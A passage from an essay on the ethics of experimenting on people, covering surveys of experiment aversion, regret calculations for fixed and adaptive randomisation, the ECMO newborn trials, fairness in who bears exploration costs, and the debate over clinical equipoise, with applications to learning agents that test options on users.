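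The difference appeared in six of seven other domains, including genetic testing and self-driving cars, though it was usually smaller. It also appeared among health professionals at Geisinger, a US hospital network. In an earlier survey there, 98 per cent of respondents agreed that the evidence supports the need for a learning health system.

The participants' comments suggest several causes. In the four studies where the researchers classified comments, 18 per cent of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1 per cent of those who read about a single policy made that complaint, although none of the descriptions mentioned consent. About a tenth of participants thought experts already knew, or ought to know, what works.

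Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn reached the opposite conclusion. In the six studies of *Critical Condition* (2019), people judged company policies and experiments that tested those policies. They accepted an experiment when they accepted every policy in it, even if the experiment involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they rejected a policy, they also rejected the experiment, but less strongly than the policy itself.

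Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, explain how Meyer and colleagues could have found a dislike of experiments where none existed. If 30 per cent of people can't eat dairy and a different 30 per cent can't eat peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30 per cent, but a random choice between them is unacceptable to 60 per cent. The fair comparison is between the experiment and each person's least acceptable option. Meyer and colleagues had asked each person about only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues paired ratings from different people, using new data to estimate how closely one person's two ratings would agree. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiment and 3.44 for the worse option. They thought the hospital story was unfair for another reason, which is that the experiment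 is the only version in which the director appears to withhold a cheap safeguard he knows about.

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) then had 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment. By the critics' own standard, the experiment did worse than the less-liked policy in four of the five scenarios (all but self-driving cars), including two that the critics themselves had preferred. But opinion was split. Across the five studies, 44 per cent of people ranked the experiment last and 37 per cent ranked it first. In a scenario about a walk-in clinic comparing two blood pressure drugs, 59 per cent ranked the experiment first even though its average rating was the lowest of the three.

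Later work has not settled how general experiment aversion is. In *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, Mažar and two colleagues (2023) reproduced the effect with the original materials but concluded from six modified versions that it is not robust. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) object that the modified versions changed many things at once and that some measures in those versions did show the effect.

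*Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (Vogt, Heck and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople during the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, 28 to 57 per cent rated the experiment below both of the options it compared, and 6 to 35 per cent rated it above both. People objected least to testing new COVID drugs and vaccines, where they had little reason to think doctors already knew the answer. Together, the studies show that a substantial minority dislikes some experiments for reasons beyond the options being tested, and that the size of the effect depends heavily on the scenario.

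### What the ratings can settle

These ratings can reveal an inconsistency but not how to resolve it. Someone who demands consent for a comparison of two drugs, but not for a doctor's untested habit of prescribing one of them, has a reason to change one of the two judgements. Meyer and colleagues mostly conclude that people should be more willing to accept the comparison. One could equally conclude that people are too tolerant of untested policies imposed on them, and Meyer and colleagues allow that it is often reasonable to want a say in those too.

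Some people also object for reasons that a rating cannot capture, such as that random assignment treats people with equal claims differently. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* reports that some people in Kenya and South Africa who were excluded from payments by chance thought this was unfair, and that such treatment can cause resentment and even conflict. If an experiment makes people feel cheated, that counts as a harm whether or not they reason well about statistics.

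Attitudes to experiments can also push institutions towards the worse choice. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that Norwegian government agencies said it was easier to introduce a programme of uncertain value on a large scale than to phase it in so that it could be studied. Meyer and colleagues worry that officials who expect complaints will either introduce programmes without testing them or experiment in secret. The operator of a learning agent can easily keep its experiments secret, because each user sees only their own version. A lack of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that users approve.

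## What exploration costs and who bears it

Even when nobody objects to an experiment, some participants receive an option that turns out to be worse than another they could have had. Regret is the total of these losses, so it can be the same whether one person loses a great deal or many people each lose a little. An operator therefore also has to look at how the losses are spread.

### Nineteen avoidable failures

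Suppose that arm $k$ succeeds with probability $p_k$, that the best arm succeeds with probability $p^*$, and that $N_k$ people receive arm $k$. The expected regret is

$$R=\sum_k (p^*-p_k)\,E[N_k]$$

Take two versions of a lesson, after which 50 and 70 per cent of pupils pass a test. Each pupil who gets the worse version costs 0.2 of a pass on average. How many pupils get it depends on how much evidence the school wants. A common standard is 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. With equal groups, each group needs

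$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2(0.6)(0.4)}+0.84\sqrt{0.5(0.5)+0.7(0.3)}\right)^2}{(0.7-0.5)^2}\approx 93$$

In the formula, 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve for a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, and 0.6 is the average pass rate. The trial requires 186 pupils. Of the 93 who get the worse lesson, about 19 fewer pass than would have with the better one.

If the school instead gives the better lesson to two pupils for every one who gets the worse, the same method requires 207 pupils. The trial has to be larger because the precision of the comparison depends heavily on the size of the smaller group. Only 69 pupils get the worse lesson, and about 14 of them fail who would have passed with the better one. Total failures rise from 74 to 76, but only because the trial includes 21 more pupils. If those 21 had waited for the smaller trial to finish and then taken the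 better lesson, about six would have failed anyway, for a total of 81 failures among the same 207 pupils. Counting only the failures inside the trial therefore makes larger trials look worse than they are, provided the extra people would have needed a lesson in any case.

But the school doesn't know which lesson is better. If it favours the wrong one, the trial needs 213 pupils, 142 of them get the worse lesson, and 28 passes are lost. A 2:1 split loses fewer passes on average than an equal split only if the school guesses right at least about two times in three. Adaptive allocation is attractive because it uses the results, rather than a guess, to decide which lesson to favour.

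### When the odds move the wrong way

Adaptive allocation can still do worse than a fixed ratio that happens to favour the better arm, because the fixed ratio helps from the first participant, before an adaptive rule has any data to use. In *Worth Adapting?*, Lee, Chen and Yin (2012) simulated trials of two treatments with success rates of 20 and 40 per cent. Under the more aggressive of their adaptive rules, the average chance of getting the better treatment began at 50 per cent and reached about 80 per cent by the fiftieth patient.

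Some trials turn out worse than that average. If the better arm fails with its first few patients, the rule assigns fewer people to it, and the mistake is slow to correct because little new data comes in. Robertson and colleagues simulated trials of 200 patients with success rates of 25 and 35 per cent. The table converts their results into numbers of patients on the worse arm. A trial counts as clearly favouring the worse arm if that arm received over 20 more patients than the better one.

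| Rule | Average on the worse arm | At least this many in 1 trial in 40 | Trials clearly favouring the worse arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 100 | 114 | 7% |
| Thompson's rule | 53 | 191 | 14% |
| Thompson's rule, damped most at the start | 75 | 114 | 4% |
| A rule that aims at a modest, calculated ratio | 92 | 105 | 0.3% |

A fixed 2:1 ratio favoring the better treatment would put 67 of the 200 patients on the worse one in every trial. Thompson's rule puts fewer there on average, but in one trial in 40 it gives the worse treatment to at least 191 patients. The cautious rules avoid such outcomes mostly by changing the allocation odds very little. Larger trials and larger differences between the treatments both make these outcomes rarer.

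A different error arises when success rates change over time. Suppose two arms are identical, but 40 per cent of the first 100 people succeed and 60 per cent of the next 100 do, perhaps because the later ones are healthier. The first 100 are split evenly, arm A gains a tiny lead by chance, and the rule then assigns 90 of the next 100 to A. On average, A ends with about 74 successes among 140 people (53 per cent) and B with 26 among 60 (43 per cent). A looks ten points better only because more of its people came later. With a fixed ratio, both arms get the same mix of early and late people. In one set of simulations that Robertson and colleagues describe, a drift of 24 percentage points raised the false alarm rate of a strongly adaptive rule from 5 per cent to almost 25. A website's users also change with holidays and school terms, and an agent can mistake that change for an effect of the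 arm it favours.

### Does adapting help the people in the trial?

In 2011 the statisticians Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin compared adaptive and fixed trials in simulations and concluded that adapting offers "modest-to-no benefits to the patients on the trial" (quoted in Lee and colleagues). With success rates of 20 and 40 per cent, they found 92.4 failures in a trial with equal allocation and 92.9 or 93.5 in an adaptive one. Yuan and Yin (2011), in *On the Usefulness of Outcome-Adaptive Randomization*, then calculated the largest reduction in failures that any adaptive rule could achieve at the same power. If the new treatment's success rate is up to 1.5 times the old one's, the best possible rule typically prevents less than 1 per cent of failures. For success rates of 50 and 70 per cent, their formula gives 0.7 per cent, or about half a failure out of 74.

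*A historical note* (Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) contains a reply to Korn and Freidlin that missed the journal's deadline in 2011. The reply objected that they had tested only one adaptive rule. With success rates of 40 and 65 per cent, and 80 per cent power, the rule favoured in the reply needed 93 patients and led to 42.6 failures. A trial with equal allocation needed 97 patients and led to 46.1 failures, and one with 2:1 allocation needed 111 and led to 48.1. The adaptive rule thus led to almost 8 per cent fewer failures than equal allocation, while Yuan and Yin's formula allows a reduction of about 1.4 per cent at these success rates. Some of the reduction in failures may therefore be an artefact of the statistical test, since ordinary tests can behave differently on adaptive data.

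All of these comparisons count failures inside the trial, so they penalise larger trials. At success rates of 20 and 40 per cent and 90 per cent power, Lee and colleagues found that an equal trial needed 134 patients, a 2:1 trial 153 and the aggressive adaptive rule 184. The adaptive trial had the most failures, 118 compared with 94 in the equal trial. But they also made a fairer comparison by extending every design to 184 patients and treating the extra ones according to the trial's result. The overall success rate was then 32.2 per cent for the equal design, 34.1 for 2:1 and 36.1 for the adaptive rule. When the new treatment was worse, succeeding 5 per cent of the time against 20 for the old, the 2:1 design did worst.

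Sim (2019) warns in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* that an adaptive trial may put more people on the worse arm even though the proportion is smaller. That can happen, but on average it did not in these simulations, where the equal trial put 67 people on the worse arm, the 2:1 trial put 51, and the adaptive rule put about 36. Adapting does seem to help participants modestly, but it makes the trial longer and an occasional run goes very badly.

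The case for adaptive randomisation is probably stronger when there are many arms. If only one of ten is any good, a trial with equal allocation gives nine in ten participants something worse. *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials* suggests fixed or fairly restricted allocation for two arms. For several new arms with a shared control, it suggests reserving a fixed and relatively large share for the control and adapting among the rest. This design would suit agents such as Kuaishou's, which test many ideas against an existing system that most of them fail to beat.

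### Successes traded for evidence

An adaptive rule gets its extra successes partly by giving up evidence. Li, Nogas and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm for Adaptive Experiments that Trade-off Statistical Analysis with Reward*, simulated an online course in which some of the 785 students saw a prompt to explain their last answer and the others didn't. A student who got the next question right counted as a success.

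| | Equal allocation | Thompson's rule | PostDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms if the prompt makes no difference | 5% | 13% | 7% |
| Power if the rates are 45 and 55 per cent | 80% | 56% | 79% |
| Correct answers at those rates | 393 | 421 | 407 |
| Power if the rates are 40 and 60 per cent | 100% | 99% | 99.7% |
| Correct answers at those rates | 393 | 463 | 455 |

For each student, their compromise, PostDiff, draws a plausible success rate for each arm from the results so far. If the two draws differ by less than a threshold, here 12.5 percentage points, it assigns the student to either arm with equal probability. Otherwise it follows Thompson's rule with fresh draws. This collects balanced evidence while the arms look similar, when assigning a student to the worse arm does little harm, and favours the arm with better results once the difference looks large.

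However, an allocation rule designed to benefit patients can weaken the evidence even when the difference between treatments is large. *Response-adaptive designs for binary responses* gives an example with 150 patients and success rates of 30 and 70 per cent, in which such a rule had about 80 per cent power, compared with 99 per cent for equal allocation.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many people will use the result. When the two versions produce correct answers 45 and 55 per cent of the time, Thompson's rule gains 28 correct answers over equal allocation. If 100,000 later students will get the version chosen, each extra percentage point in the chance of choosing the wrong one means 100 fewer correct answers on average.

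### How many people are worth exposing

A trial's horizon is the number of people, present and future, whose treatment its result will affect. The statisticians Frank Anscombe and Theodore Colton introduced the idea independently in 1963. Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, contrasts coronary artery disease, which kills about 380,000 people a year in the United States, with Tay–Sachs disease, a fatal genetic disorder that affects fewer than 50 newborns a year there. A trial with thousands of heart patients can be justified because so many others will benefit. A Tay–Sachs trial would benefit hardly anyone outside it, so Berry would give a new therapy to every available patient until the death rate showed that it was no improvement.

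Suppose an experimenter gives each of two arms to $n$ people and then gives the winner to everyone else in a horizon of $N$. If $\Delta$ is the difference in success rates, the total expected regret is

$$R(n)=\Delta\,\bigl[\,n+(N-2n)\,P_{\text{wrong}}(n)\,\bigr]$$

where $P_{\text{wrong}}(n)$ is the chance that the worse arm wins. A larger trial puts more people on the worse arm but makes a wrong choice less likely, and that chance falls roughly exponentially. For the lessons with pass rates of 50 and 70 per cent, 94 pupils per arm leave about 1 chance in 470 of picking the worse lesson, 192 leave 1 in 46,000, and 293 leave 1 in 4.5 million. These are also the group sizes that minimise total regret for horizons of 10,000, 1 million and 100 million people. Multiplying the horizon by a hundred justifies only about a hundred more people per arm, so the number worth exposing grows roughly as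 the logarithm of the horizon.

A service with 100 million users would therefore try the two lessons on 586 of them, about six in a million. The expected regret across all 100 million users would be about 63 passes. Smaller differences take more people to detect. If the lessons differed by one percentage point, the best test would need about 70,000 people per arm, which is still only 0.14 per cent of users across both arms.

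### A limit on each person's loss

The same numbers that make a huge service look ideal for experiments also mean that tiny benefits to many people can outweigh a serious harm to a few. Suppose that a discovery would save each of 100 million users one minute, and that an agent can make it only by trying something that takes a hundred hours from each of 1,000 users. Together, users would gain 100 million minutes and lose 6 million. An agent that maximises the total would go ahead, even if each of the 1,000 lost sixteen times as much.

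Sim discusses the distinction that the French statisticians Joseph Lellouch and Daniel Schwartz drew between collective and individual ethics in clinical trials. Collective ethics aims at the greatest total benefit, while individual ethics aims at the greatest benefit for each person at the moment of treatment. Defenders of adaptive allocation often appeal to individual ethics, but Sim replies that better odds for most participants are a benefit to the group, since some participants still get the arm that is doing worse. Strict individual ethics would rule out nearly all exploration, because each person would do best with the option that currently looks best. A workable norm is that an operator may pursue the greatest total benefit only if no one person's expected loss exceeds a set limit.

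Let $v_0(x)$ be the expected outcome for a person with characteristics $x$ under the option they would otherwise get, and $v_a(x)$ the expected outcome under arm $a$. The agent may use arm $a$ on that person only if

$$v_0(x)-v_a(x)\le c$$

where $c$ is the largest loss the operator may impose. The limit has to apply to the arm a person actually receives, and not to the lottery that assigns it. Otherwise the agent could give all 100 million users an equal, tiny chance of the hundred-hour loss and call each person's expected loss negligible, although 1,000 of them would still suffer it.

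The limit on expected loss also has to account for differences between people. *Beyond ATE* (Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi, 2025) gives the example of an interface change that makes experienced users more productive but drives newcomers away. The average effect may be positive while the newcomers' loss is well over the limit. The same person may also take part in many experiments at once, so an operator needs a limit on each person's combined losses as well as a limit for each experiment. A small chance of catastrophe can have a low expected loss, so the operator should separately exclude any arm with a realistic chance of serious harm that the usual option doesn't carry.

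Computer scientists have studied algorithms called conservative bandits, which explore only while their performance stays close to that of an existing option. In the standard version, the total reward so far must never fall below a set share, such as 90 per cent, of what the existing option would have produced. This protects the operator better than it protects the users, because an agent that has served a million people well could then cause severe losses for a few and still meet the constraint. Other versions apply the constraint to each step separately, which is close to the limit above if each step concerns a different person.

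Such a constraint makes it hard to start on an untried arm, because the agent has no results to show that the loss will be small. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as simulations, expert judgement, volunteers, or a design that keeps every option close to one already known to be safe. If nobody can give a reason to expect a small loss, the agent shouldn't try the arm on users. This will delay or prevent some useful discoveries.

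### Newborns and the artificial lung

A limit on expected loss is easiest to apply when the usual option is safe. In 1985 Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported a trial of ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation) in newborn babies who were likely to die under the usual treatment. ECMO adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body while the lungs recover. The doctors believed that it saved lives and wanted as few babies as possible to go without it.

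The trial used a rule called randomised play-the-winner, which works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. The ball drawn decides a baby's treatment and then goes back. Each survival adds a ball for the same treatment, and each death adds a ball for the other. The first baby got ECMO and survived, which raised the next baby's chance of ECMO to two thirds. But that baby got conventional treatment and died, which raised the chance to three quarters. All the later babies got ECMO and survived. Robertson and colleagues count 11 survivors on ECMO and one death on conventional treatment, although another review, *Pediatric ECMO Research*, counts only ten babies in the trial.

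The rule kept babies off the treatment that was doing worse, but it meant that only one baby received conventional treatment. If the treatments were equally good and one of the 12 babies was going to die on either, there was a one in twelve chance that it would be that baby. Many doctors remained unconvinced. In a second US trial, investigators assigned babies in equal proportions until four had died in one arm, and then gave all later babies the other treatment. Four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died, and none of the nine on ECMO did. Both trials caused controversy over consent and randomisation, and Robertson and colleagues report that this discouraged adaptive randomisation for about 20 years.

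A larger UK trial in the 1990s randomly assigned babies to conventional care or to referral to one of five ECMO centres. In the results reported in 1996, 30 of the 93 babies in the ECMO group had died, compared with 54 of the 92 in the conventional group. If those were the true death rates, about 24 of the deaths in the conventional group were avoidable.

Regret within the Michigan trial was very low, at most one avoidable death, but the horizon included every later baby with failing lungs. The result persuaded too few people, so other babies kept receiving conventional treatment, both in later trials and outside them. Nearly a third of the UK babies referred for ECMO died, which suggests that the Michigan result was too hopeful, though the two groups of babies may have differed. The benefit didn't clearly extend to adults either. *Ethics in extracorporeal life support* reports that only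 one of four randomised trials in adults with failing lungs found an advantage.

Acting on a result is easier for the operator of a learning agent, who doesn't have to persuade a profession first. But the operator can also act on weak evidence that nobody else has checked.

A limit on expected loss might not have ruled out the UK trial. Someone convinced by the Michigan results would have expected a terrible loss for each baby in the conventional group, while a doctor who doubted them and worried about ECMO's dangers might have expected none. Applying the limit therefore requires deciding whose estimate counts, which is the problem equipoise addresses.

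### Going first

Later participants in an adaptive trial usually have better prospects than earlier ones. Berry states as a general principle that it is always better to get a disease later. He works out the best possible strategy for four patients and two treatments that nobody knows anything about. The patients' chances of success, in order of arrival, are 0.50, 0.58, 0.56 and 0.58. With a hundred patients, the average chance rises to 0.65.

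Scott Saxman, a clinical researcher whose argument Sim discusses, considers this unfair to people who differ only in when they enrolled. Christopher Palmer answered that treating later patients better is "what medical progress is all about anyway". Sim rejects the comparison because investigators choose the trial's rule and have to justify its effects, while nobody chooses when people fall ill. Patients can't all avoid the disadvantage by enrolling later, because the sickest don't have time to wait and the trial would produce no results if everyone waited.

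Palmer seems right about the earliest participants. An adaptive rule that starts at even odds gives them the same chance of getting the better treatment as an equal trial would, so keeping the odds even for later participants would not help them. A late participant assigned to the losing arm has a better complaint, because the evidence against that arm may be strong by then.

People also mind such differences more when they can see them. Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi recall that in 2000 Amazon randomly varied the prices of DVDs to learn how demand responded. When customers discovered that others were paying less for the same disc, they accused the company of price discrimination.

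Software operators can often repair some of the unfairness. Moving participants to the better arm halfway through a medical trial may ruin the comparison, but once an online test is over, the operator can give the winning version to everyone who had the losing one. Regular users then benefit from what the agent learned from testing on them, but one-time visitors and pupils who have already sat their exam don't. Operators should therefore switch early participants to the better version as soon as the test allows, and vary who gets new versions first.

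### Which groups do the exploring

Suppose an agent will try a new lesson on 200 pupils, can choose them from either of two schools, and predicts that 40 per cent will pass. With the existing lesson, 60 per cent pass in one school and 50 per cent in the other. Each trial therefore reduces the expected number of passes by 0.2 in the stronger school and 0.1 in the weaker one. An agent that minimises total regret will run all 200 trials in the weaker school, for an expected loss of 20 passes, compared with 30 if it divided the trials equally. The whole loss falls on the weaker school because its pass rate was already lower.

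In *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, Jackie Baek and Vivek Farias (2021) proved that, in their model, algorithms that minimise total regret put the burden of exploration on the most disadvantaged groups whenever possible. To divide the burden more fairly, they borrow a solution from bargaining theory. They calculate how much regret each group would have if it learned alone, then maximise the product of the groups' reductions in regret from learning together. A group whose regret barely falls makes the product small, so the solution avoids leaving any group in that position. They found that this fairer division adds little to total regret.

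Raghavan and colleagues showed earlier that the presence of one population can reduce what another gets from a learning system, and that in some cases no algorithm can prevent this. But they also identified conditions in which users vary so much that a system can learn well without making anyone explore, just by giving each person its current best guess.

Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi reach a more reassuring conclusion than Baek and Farias. They find that designs that make the best possible trade between regret and accurate estimates also spread the loss fairly between groups, without being told to. The results probably differ because the experimenters have different goals. Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi want an accurate estimate for every kind of person, which requires some exploration in every group, whereas an agent designed only to maximize reward can learn from one group and apply the lesson to another.

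Excluding a group from all exploration can also harm it, because the agent never learns what works for its members. Operators should record regret separately for each group and compare it with what that group gains from the results. They should not concentrate exploration on people merely because their existing service is poor.

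## Equipoise: which options may be tried on a person

A limit on expected loss is only as reliable as the estimate of that loss, and doctors' estimates differed widely in the trials of the artificial lung for newborns. Medical ethicists faced the same difficulty because a doctor's duty to each patient can conflict with assigning treatments at random. If a doctor prefers one of two treatments and the trial splits patients equally, half of them get the one their own doctor considers worse. Equipoise is uncertainty about which treatment is better, and it might excuse this, but ethicists have argued for fifty years about who has to be uncertain.

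### One doctor's uncertainty

The legal scholar Charles Fried proposed in 1974 that a doctor who personally has no preference between a trial's arms may randomise patients. The patient then loses nothing by being randomised, because the doctor had no better choice to make. Ethicists now call this state theoretical equipoise. *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation* (London, 2017) presents it as a way to satisfy two principles: research should produce something of social value, and nobody should knowingly give a person an option that is credibly worse than another one available.

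Theoretical equipoise rarely lasts long enough to be useful. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, called it "overwhelmingly fragile" because slight evidence or even a hunch can upset it. The early findings that make a trial worth running may already have given the investigator a preference. If they haven't, the first patients' results probably will, since the first pair of results adds as much to the final statistics as the last pair. Hiding the interim results from the doctors doesn't help. Freedman compared a doctor who agrees not to see them with one who never calls the laboratory for a patient's test results. A trial of breast cancer treatments had closed because it could not enrol enough patients, and its investigators attributed much of the difficulty to their own preferences.

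London adds that the condition picks out the wrong trials. When high-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer was new, many doctors were convinced it was better than the standard treatment, while others thought it more likely to do harm. If every doctor had held a firm view, theoretical equipoise would have forbidden the trial that could settle their disagreement. It would also allow a trial of two drugs that doctors already know are equally good, even though nobody would learn anything from it.

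### A divided profession

Freedman moved the uncertainty from the individual doctor to the profession. Clinical equipoise exists when there is "honest, professional disagreement among expert clinicians" about which treatment is better, or when evidence for a new treatment is about to cause such disagreement. The experts must disagree when the trial starts, and the trial's design must make it reasonable to expect the results to settle the dispute. The trial may continue until the evidence for one treatment is so strong that no open-minded clinician who knew the results would still prefer the other.

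An investigator can therefore run a trial while strongly preferring one arm, and may even admit to wanting that arm for a relative. Freedman thought this ethical because good medicine depends on what the profession can publicly justify. A medical licence shows that a doctor has learned what the profession knows, not that the doctor guesses well, and ignoring a private hunch is not malpractice.

*Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* (Binik, Weijer and colleagues, 2011) describes an additional rule about individual patients, the clinical judgment principle. A doctor may not enrol a patient, or keep one in a trial, if doing so would be medically irresponsible and the evidence for this would probably convince the doctor's colleagues. For example, experts may disagree about which of two blood pressure drugs is better for patients in general, but they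 would all avoid giving one of the drugs to a patient who is allergic to it.

### Do researchers owe what doctors owe?

In *A critique of clinical equipoise* (2003), Franklin Miller and Howard Brody concluded that research and treatment have fundamentally different ethics and that ethicists should abandon clinical equipoise.

Miller and Brody's *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics* (2007) separates two principles that other writers had treated as one. Under the honest null hypothesis principle, investigators must not already know the answer to their question. Under the no inferior treatment principle, they must never randomise anyone to an option they know to be worse than another treatment in the trial or than the standard one. A trial that compares a new antidepressant with a placebo can meet the first principle but break the second. Nobody knows whether the new drug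 beats a placebo, but effective antidepressants already exist, so the placebo group gets something inferior. Miller and Brody would allow some trials of this kind if the risks are modest and the patients agree.

They also doubt that a doctor who randomises treatment is giving ordinary care. In ordinary care, a doctor wouldn't choose between two acceptable drugs by tossing a coin and then not know which one the patient received. If clinical equipoise is all that the duty of care requires, the doctor becomes "nothing more than a medication-dispensing machine". Trials also include blood tests, scans and biopsies that carry some risk and don't benefit the patient, and nobody justifies these by equipoise.

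Binik and colleagues report Paul Miller and Charles Weijer's reply that a difference in purpose doesn't automatically cancel a duty, since the prohibitions on murder and fraud apply to many different activities. Miller and Weijer add that if the duty lapsed in research, doctors would have to ignore their professional obligations to their own patients whenever they ran a study. This shows that the duty might survive in research, but not how much of it does. London argues, more convincingly, that the requirement never depended on being a doctor. Under a principle of equal regard, nobody may show less care for some participants' interests in order to advance science or benefit other people. The coin toss seems strange in ordinary care because it serves no purpose there, but it does serve one in a trial, where the patient still gets a treatment that a competent doctor would have chosen.

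Whether trials need equipoise is still disputed. Rid and Miller called the requirement a mistake thirty years after Freedman proposed it, and their opponents answered that the alternatives ask patients for more altruism without any clear gain. Miller and Brody's alternative is a non-exploitation framework, and *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* (Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as two requirements. Investigators must not expose participants to excessive risk for the sake of science, and participants must understand that they are volunteering for an experiment. Anyone who gives up equipoise has to rely more heavily on consent, and an operator can't use this framework to justify testing on people who don't know about it.

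### Does shifting the odds admit that equipoise is gone?

Response-adaptive randomisation seems to make matters worse, because early results change the odds of getting each treatment. Scott Saxman, the clinical researcher who objected to treating early and late patients differently, wrote that "equipoise is disturbed as soon as data are available" and the odds begin to move. The argument is that equal odds reflect no preference between the arms, that moving the odds towards the arm that is doing better means judging the other inferior, and that giving someone an inferior treatment is wrong even if it is done less often. The statistician Richard Royall concluded that once the evidence justifies lowering the chance of the worse arm, a doctor committed to personal care must give the next patient the better one, "not just with high probability, but with certainty".

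Sim argues that if the evidence is good enough to divert some patients from an arm, the investigators have to explain why it isn't good enough to stop the trial and divert all of them, and why patients already on the losing arm should stay there.

London replies that equipoise depends on whether each arm is admissible, not on whether the odds are equal. An arm is admissible if at least a reasonable minority of informed experts would recommend it for this patient. Suppose some competent doctors recommend treatment A, others B and others C. A patient who happens to see a doctor who recommends B gets B with certainty, and nobody accuses that doctor of wrongdoing. If it is permissible to give the patient B with certainty, it is also permissible to give it with any lower probability. The same is true of A and C, so any odds over the three treatments are permissible, whether equal or unequal, fixed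 or changing. But if no competent doctor would give this patient a fourth treatment, D, the same reasoning bars the trial from including it, even at odds of one in a thousand.

In the earlier example of Thompson's rule, the ninth person's chance of getting B was only 0.10. But a doctor who already believed in B would be unlikely to give it up because of results from eight patients, so B is still admissible and the ninth person may receive it.

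London also interprets the changing odds as the chance, in an idealised health system, that a randomly chosen doctor favours each treatment. Doctors change their minds at different speeds, so as results come in, more of them favour A and fewer favour the others. Critics see a preference in the odds because they picture the trial as a single agent whose beliefs the odds express.

A critic could respond by averaging the camps' opinions and saying that the profession as a whole now prefers A. London answers that an average can depend on things that every expert considers irrelevant, such as the weather in Beijing. Suppose one expert gives A a 90 per cent chance of being better, and also thinks it 90 per cent likely that it rained in Beijing today. Another puts both chances at 10 per cent. Neither sees any connection between the two. Their average gives A a 50 per cent chance, but once they learn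 that it did rain, the same averaged opinion gives

$$P(A\mid \text{rain})=\frac{\tfrac12(0.9\times0.9)+\tfrac12(0.1\times0.1)}{\tfrac12(0.9)+\tfrac12(0.1)}=0.82$$

In the average, a good guess about the weather counts as a sign of medical skill. London's other answer, that doctors don't have to follow the average, is more persuasive. Doctors who still believe in B would go on prescribing it after the trial stopped, so stopping wouldn't protect their patients, and nobody would learn from what happened to them.

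Sim distinguishes two models of equipoise. Under E1, equipoise is lost as soon as any data favour one arm, and investigators must then adjust the odds of assignment to each arm. Under E2, equipoise lasts until the data would convince the profession. Sim finds London's defence of unequal odds persuasive and notes that ordinary trials often use fixed unequal odds, but objects to changing the odds during a trial. If the present odds are permissible under E2, new data give no obvious moral reason to change them. E1 does give a reason, but by Royall's argument that reason requires much more than a shift in the odds.

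Sim is right that clinical equipoise supplies no reason to adapt, but regret does. Equipoise determines which arms may be in the trial, and the wish to avoid failures can guide the odds of assigning a patient to each. Sim would point out that setting the odds this way appeals to collective ethics, but the choice is only among treatments that some competent doctor would recommend to the individual patient. This argument doesn't need London's picture of growing and shrinking camps, which helps because Thompson's rule doesn't measure what any doctor believes.

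### The exchange of 2026

The dispute reopened in the journal *Clinical Trials* in August 2026, when Baas and colleagues argued that designers should justify the choice between fixed and adaptive trials on ethical grounds, instead of treating fixed equal odds as the gold standard. In one of three commentaries, the statistician Colin Begg called response-adaptive randomisation "explicitly unethical". In *Rejoinder* (2026), Baas, Pin and colleagues, including London, took Begg to assume that equipoise means perfect fifty-fifty uncertainty across the profession.

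They gave three reasons to reject that assumption. A trial can be valuable even when every expert is certain, because it can settle a dispute between those with opposite views. Expert opinion is also rarely split evenly, even before a trial begins. Finally, a fifty-fifty rule would make it unethical to randomise patients to a treatment that 40 per cent of experts favour, even though those experts may ethically give it to all their own patients.

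The last reason seems decisive against a fifty-fifty rule, but 40 per cent of experts is an easy case, and it is harder to say whether 2 per cent could keep an arm admissible. London concedes that someone has to decide when a minority stops being reasonable, and that minorities are sometimes right. Ethics reviewers disagree even about the simpler case of giving participants unequal odds of assignment to each arm. *Heterogeneous perception of the ethical legitimacy of unbalanced randomization* reports a survey in which 148 review board members rated, from 0 to 10, whether unequal odds respect equipoise. The average was 4.5, with a standard deviation of 3.3.

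Some of the confusion comes from the defenders of adaptive trials. Bothwell and Kesselheim (2017) observe in *The Real‐World Ethics of Adaptive‐Design Clinical Trials* that ethical arguments about these designs tend to focus on theoretical equipoise, though they themselves consider clinical equipoise the more reliable standard. Anyone who recommends adapting because the trial's results now favor A is open to Royall's reply.

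### When equipoise is hard to establish

Heynemann and colleagues ask whether anyone can tell if a modern cancer trial is in equipoise. They think the concept works well for a conventional late-stage trial of a new drug against standard care, but less well for trials that merge early and late stages or keep adding new arms for years. During a long trial, standard care outside the trial may improve until the comparison arm is out of date, and each new arm needs its own equipoise check. If reviewers can't establish equipoise, Heynemann and colleagues suggest using other tools as well. One is Søren Holm and colleagues' concept of randomisation risk, the risk of being assigned to an arm that experts know or suspect to be inferior. That risk should stay below a threshold, and participants should know about it.

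In *New oncology trial designs and equipoise*, Kimmelman (2026) replies that equipoise need not concern treatment decisions. Early on, experts may disagree about whether a drug is worth developing, while almost all agree that it isn't ready for ordinary use. Later, they may disagree about whether it beats standard care. Each stage of testing should begin when experts are divided about a real decision and end when there is enough evidence for them to agree. Kimmelman bases this on "moral efficiency", or getting the most useful information from each patient enrolled.

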